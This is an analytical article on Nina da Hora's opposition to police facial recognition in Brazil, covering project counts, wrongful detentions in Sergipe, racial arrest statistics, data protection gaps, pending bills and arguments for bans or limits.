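Da Hora objects to police cameras themselves, not only to their mistakes, and few Brazilian politicians share this position. Police forces across the country use facial recognition, and governments of the left and the right have paid for it. Coalitions do most of the campaigning against it, and da Hora's involvement in them is easier to confirm than her institute's.

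### Police use

The most useful counts of facial recognition projects in public security come from O Panóptico, a monitoring project at CESeC, a centre for research on security and citizenship at Candido Mendes University in Rio. Brasil de Fato (2023) reported a count of about 200 in December 2023. CESeC coordinator Pablo Nunes gave a figure of 442 in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, his September 2025 slides for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. He estimated that these projects could monitor 87 million people. That probably means people who live where a project operates, since nobody has counted the faces that the cameras scan.

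CESeC also worked with the federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) on a national survey of biometric surveillance. Slides on their *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025) give an early count of 337 projects. Alex Rodrigues of the public news agency Agência Brasil reported that the researchers had found 376 by April 2025. Some of the increase may come from better counting. Four states, including Sergipe, did not answer the researchers' questions.

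The researchers trace the spread of facial recognition to the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics. Rio's state government began a pilot in Copacabana in 2019. After a 2021 raid in the Jacarezinho favela killed 28 people, the police argued for video monitoring there, and the project expanded with 22 cameras. Copacabana is still a showcase for the technology. The military police, the state force that patrols the streets, plan to use 77 facial recognition cameras at this year's New Year celebrations there, according to DOL's *Réveillon em Copacabana terá 77 câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026).

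### The detention of Gildeane Taislane Santos

In November 2023, military police detained Gildeane Taislane Santos, a young Black woman, at Pré-Caju, a music festival in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, after a facial recognition system confused her with a wanted person. Santos recalls in *Surveillance Algorithms*, a feature article on facial recognition in Brazil, that officers took her phone, smashed her glass on the floor and put her in a police car. She had left her identity card at home. Her parents brought it to the police station, where a quick check showed the mistake.

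The article dates the incident to 7 November but places it in "another part of Copacabana", which is in a different state, so its smaller details may be unreliable. According to the headline of a local news report linked in the article, Santos made a formal complaint to the police's internal affairs office.

An officer who treated the alert as a lead could have asked Santos her name and checked it against the warrant before taking her anywhere. The false match also doesn't explain the broken glass. Better software would make such incidents rarer but would not change how officers behave after a false match.

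Five months later, facial recognition produced another false match in the same city. Military police took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, from the stands during the state football championship final. They searched him roughly, questioned him, and told him about the false match only after checking his documents. Bastos described the experience on social media, and the outcry led Sergipe's government to suspend police use of the technology.

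CESeC documented 24 such errors between 2019 and April 2025. The true number is probably much higher, because many people would rather forget the experience than tell a reporter about it. According to Rodrigues, the CESeC and DPU report also found that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a mistaken identity. He does not explain which stops the researchers counted, so the figure may not hold for the whole country.

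### The 90% figure

Articles about facial recognition in Brazil often repeat the claim that more than 90% of the people arrested through it are Black. *Surveillance Algorithms* states this in the present tense beside a warning from da Hora, although the figure isn't hers.

Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of groups that monitor public security, studied arrests made using facial recognition in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba in 2019. It counted 151 people arrested, more than 90% of them Black, as Brasil de Fato reports. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gives the same percentage for 184 arrests that year and credits CESeC's researchers. The larger number may come from a later count that covered more of the year.

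The sample is small and old. It comes from four states when police were only starting to use the technology, and Bahia alone now reports thousands of arrests. Nunes has said there are many more arrests than his team can track, so the researchers used the cases they could find rather than a random sample. Neither news outlet explains how the researchers established each person's race.

The percentage doesn't measure accuracy either. If 90% of the people on a list of wanted faces were Black, about 90% of the people arrested would be Black even if the software never made a mistake. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at O Panóptico, told *Surveillance Algorithms* that the police use the National Justice Council's database of people with outstanding warrants. She describes the database as training data, but it is the list that the software searches. She expects its racial make-up to resemble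 that of Brazil's mostly Black prison population. A mostly Black list also exposes Black passers-by to more false matches.

The 2019 figure is therefore decent evidence of whom the police were arresting with the cameras, and it supports an argument about policing and the courts. An argument that the software is faulty needs other evidence, such as the NIST tests. A claim about 2026 would need new data, which the state governments that run the systems are best placed to publish.

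### The gap in data protection law

The LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, classifies biometric data as sensitive. An organisation that collects such data must have a legitimate purpose, take no more than it needs and be open about what it does. However, article 4 exempts data processing for public security, national defence and criminal investigation. It calls for a separate law on these uses, but Congress has never passed one. The constitution and any local rules still apply, but states and cities can install cameras without common standards for accuracy, storage or audits. According to *Surveillance Algorithms*, the national data protection authority (ANPD) has no direct authority over these projects.

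In August 2026 the ANPD suspended the use of facial recognition to take attendance in schools in the state of Paraná. It found no adequate legal rule for handling such sensitive data and saw risks to the data's security, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Agência suspende uso de reconhecimento facial para chamadas escolares no Paraná* (2026). Because of the exemption, the ANPD cannot also stop the police from using facial recognition cameras in public places there, such as bus stops.

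Several bills would fill part of the gap. PL 3.495/2019 proposes a temporary moratorium on the technology, and PL 2.144/2021 would require transparency and audits. The Chamber put a newer bill, PL 1828/23, on its agenda for the week of 14 July 2026, though that does not guarantee a vote. According to the Câmara dos Deputados article *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*, the bill would allow facial recognition in streets, public buildings, stations and train carriages, subject to human intervention and data security. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and a record that auditors could check. The bill would also forbid mass surveillance, but unless the final text defines that term carefully, it is hard to see what the ban would rule out if police could put cameras in any street.

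### The AI bill

PL 2338/2023 is a much broader bill on artificial intelligence. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and the Chamber set up a special committee on it in April 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote to wait for an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In November the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, still called regulation the main challenge and argued for flexible rules that could keep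 up with the technology, according to Borges (2026) in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*.

The bill bans remote real-time biometric identification in public places but lets the police use it in certain cases. The version in Nunes's slides allows it when "strictly necessary" to prevent a concrete threat or to find a crime victim, a missing person or a specific person suspected of a serious crime. According to Rodrigues's account of the CESeC and DPU report, the Senate's text has broader exceptions, which include criminal investigations, crimes in progress and the recapture of fugitives.

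The difference would determine whether much of today's use could continue. An exception for fugitives would let the police keep searching crowds for anyone wanted on a warrant. If they could look only for suspects in serious crimes, they would have to remove many people from their lists. Nunes thinks even the narrower wording is too vague, because the bill doesn't define "serious crime" and doesn't require a specific law on how the police may use the technology.

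### The case for the cameras

Governments point to arrests made with facial recognition. In Bahia, which uses the technology more than almost any other state, it had helped police arrest more than 6,400 fugitives by mid-October 2026, according to Pimenta's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 6,4 mil foragidos na Bahia* (2026). About 2,000 of these arrests came in 2026, close to the 2,060 made in all of 2025. Some of those people had probably avoided the courts for years, so their arrests seem to have some value. *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), an article in a Brazilian public security journal, also assesses the technology's effectiveness in arresting fugitives. Most of its authors' contact addresses belong to Rio's military police.

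Political conditions also favour security technology. Brazil had around 38,000 violent deaths in 2024, and *Segurança pública utiliza inteligência artificial com foco em proteção de dados* (Rebello, 2026) describes popular support for using AI against crime. *Câmeras, IA e repressão unem candidatos dos estados com polícias mais letais* (Freitas, 2026), published before the 2026 elections, reports that in the states where police kill the most people, candidates from the left to the far right promised more security technology and ignored police killings.

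Critics reply that arrests are the wrong measure. Nunes cites a difference-in-differences study of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera programme, which compared the change in crime where the programme operates with the change over the same period where it doesn't. The study found that the cameras, which cost R$10 million a month, made no significant difference to the city's crime figures. This is consistent with Bahia's figures, since police can arrest people on old warrants without reducing future crime, but it undermines the promise that the cameras prevent crime. Lima makes a similar point about Salvador, Bahia's capital, where crime has not fallen and police killings have risen, but without a comparison these trends don't show what effect the cameras had.

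Bahia Notícias reported in *Reconhecimento facial localiza 870 devedores de pensão alimentícia na Bahia em 2026* that the system in Bahia located 870 people with warrants for unpaid child support between January and September 2026. If they are among the year's 2,000 or so arrests, they make up roughly two-fifths of the total. This may help mothers waiting for the money. But governments usually justify citywide surveillance as a way to catch dangerous criminals, and a person who owes child support is not a criminal suspect under the narrower exception in the AI bill.

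Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* puts spending on the technology in Bahia at R$600 million since 2019. That is about R$94,000 for each of 6,400 arrests, although the equipment will keep working and the police may use it for other purposes. O Panóptico estimates that the money could have bought 1,500 intensive-care ambulances. The CESeC and DPU survey found at least R$160 million of public investment across the 23 states and federal district that answered, which must be far too low if the Bahia figure is right. The lack of a reliable national total is a good argument for the transparency that the researchers want.

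### Bans and limits

Da Hora's criticism goes beyond wrongful arrests. She told *Surveillance Algorithms* that police had already used facial recognition on football supporters, protests and street Carnival parades, and that this discourages people from protesting. The effect does not depend on errors, because a system that recognised every demonstrator correctly would frighten some of them more than an inaccurate one.

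The institute publishes its own project on the subject, *Reconhecimento Artificial* ("Artificial Recognition"), on its website. *Surveillance Algorithms* links to the project when it introduces da Hora but does not describe its contents or demands. The title alone doesn't show whether the institute wants a ban.

Da Hora also worked with Conectas, a Brazilian human rights organisation, on the report *Eyes on the Watchers*. The article credits her, not the institute. Conectas listed the Portuguese edition as a set of principles on facial recognition from INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations. Principles for the police usually set conditions on what they may do, so the report probably favours limits on police use of the technology.

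The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), of which da Hora is a member, calls for a ban on facial recognition. Its supporters set out their position in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais*, an open letter that this coalition of digital rights groups forwarded to the Senate. The signatories ask for a total ban in public security because the technology allows the authorities to single people out and track them. By December 2023, 50 organisations had signed a letter from the campaign. Da Hora's membership does not by itself commit the institute to supporting a ban.

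The campaign also worked with the digital rights organisation Access Now and an Argentine group against police repression on a 2024 guide for people whom facial recognition might misidentify. The guide advises them to ask why the police are arresting them, identify themselves, ask bystanders to film and let someone know. Santos would have found it difficult to identify herself because she did not have her identity card.

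Someone can consistently work for both a ban and limits. Nunes told the Chamber that a general ban would be the most responsible choice, but also listed what the law should require if Congress refuses, including independent audits, human supervision and a way to contest decisions. The CESeC and DPU report recommends a national law, prior judicial authorisation before investigators use the results, and time limits on storing biometric data. Da Hora may be reasoning the same way in supporting a campaign for a ban while helping with a set of principles. With more than 400 projects running, limits look much easier to win than a ban, but campaigners risk getting a weak law that gives the cameras a legal basis they now lack.

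### AI and internet governance

The institute is named more clearly in work on AI and internet governance. It organised a debate at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) with Timnit Gebru, who co-authored *Gender Shades* and founded the research institute DAIR. The other organisers were the feminist digital rights organisation Coding Rights, the research laboratory MediaLab and the Latin American surveillance research network Lavits. According to Coding Rights' *Distributed Artificial Intelligence?*, the debate was about strengthening alternative AI systems for the common good, and public officials, researchers and artists attended.

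In an interview during the event, Gebru discussed "federated" AI, in which separate groups run their own models and keep control of their data but agree on how their systems work together. For example, a group with a good Yoruba translation system could let others use it without giving its recordings to a large company. This idea fits the institute's interest in digital sovereignty and is more concrete than the community control that da Hora outlines in her essay. Gebru wrote the related policy paper with Joana Varon of Coding Rights and the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, so the institute is known to have contributed only to the event.

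Ray Baniwa represented the institute at CGI.br's round table on the environment and technology in July 2025, a few months before Belém hosted the UN climate conference COP30. The round table was part of a school on internet governance. Barbosa, Kremer and colleagues (2026) published the conversation in *TIC, governança da internet, gênero, raça e diversidade* and thanked da Hora for her earlier work on the series' editorial board.

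Another speaker, the internet pioneer Carlos Afonso, recalled that the 1992 Earth Summit had brought Brazil its first permanent internet connections. He also criticised the usual division of internet governance among governments, companies and civil society as a "cage" that leaves other groups without proper representation. This matters to an Indigenous communicator because a seat for "civil society" can easily go to a São Paulo non-profit that has never worked in the Amazon.

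Race was also a problem in the making of the AI bill. Silva and Silva (2024) point out in *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* that none of the 18 legal experts on the Senate's 2022 commission on AI regulation was Black. Groups of Black lawyers and of women working on privacy sent the commission written proposals. Silva and Silva's collection began as a submission to the UN's special rapporteur on racism, with contributors from several Brazilian organisations, but Instituto da Hora is not listed among them. The institute may have sent comments elsewhere, but its role in the coalition's letters and in the drafting of the bill is much harder to establish than its role in the Gebru debate.

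### Da Hora's council seats

Da Hora has more direct access to government through her own appointments. She is a member of the Council for Sustainable Economic and Social Development, which advises Brazil's president, and she advises the council on technology and AI. In 2022 she served on the electoral transparency commission of the Superior Electoral Court, the body that runs Brazilian elections. President Jair Bolsonaro was then attacking the country's electronic voting machines without evidence, so a computer scientist who could explain technology to the public was a sensible choice.

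She holds these seats personally, not on behalf of the institute. As an adviser, she can raise the institute's concerns with people who might never read a non-profit's report, but she doesn't decide policy. The presidential council also has no power over state governments, which command the military police and buy many of the cameras.

Her place on TikTok's Brazilian safety council is more awkward. The council could plausibly discuss the platform practices she criticises in her 2026 essay, and she may be able to get a bad rule changed before it affects anyone. But TikTok can point to a well-known critic among its advisers whether or not it takes her advice. There seems to be little published debate about her combining the two roles. It would help to know whether the company pays its council members, whether they can criticise it publicly and how often it has followed their recommendations.
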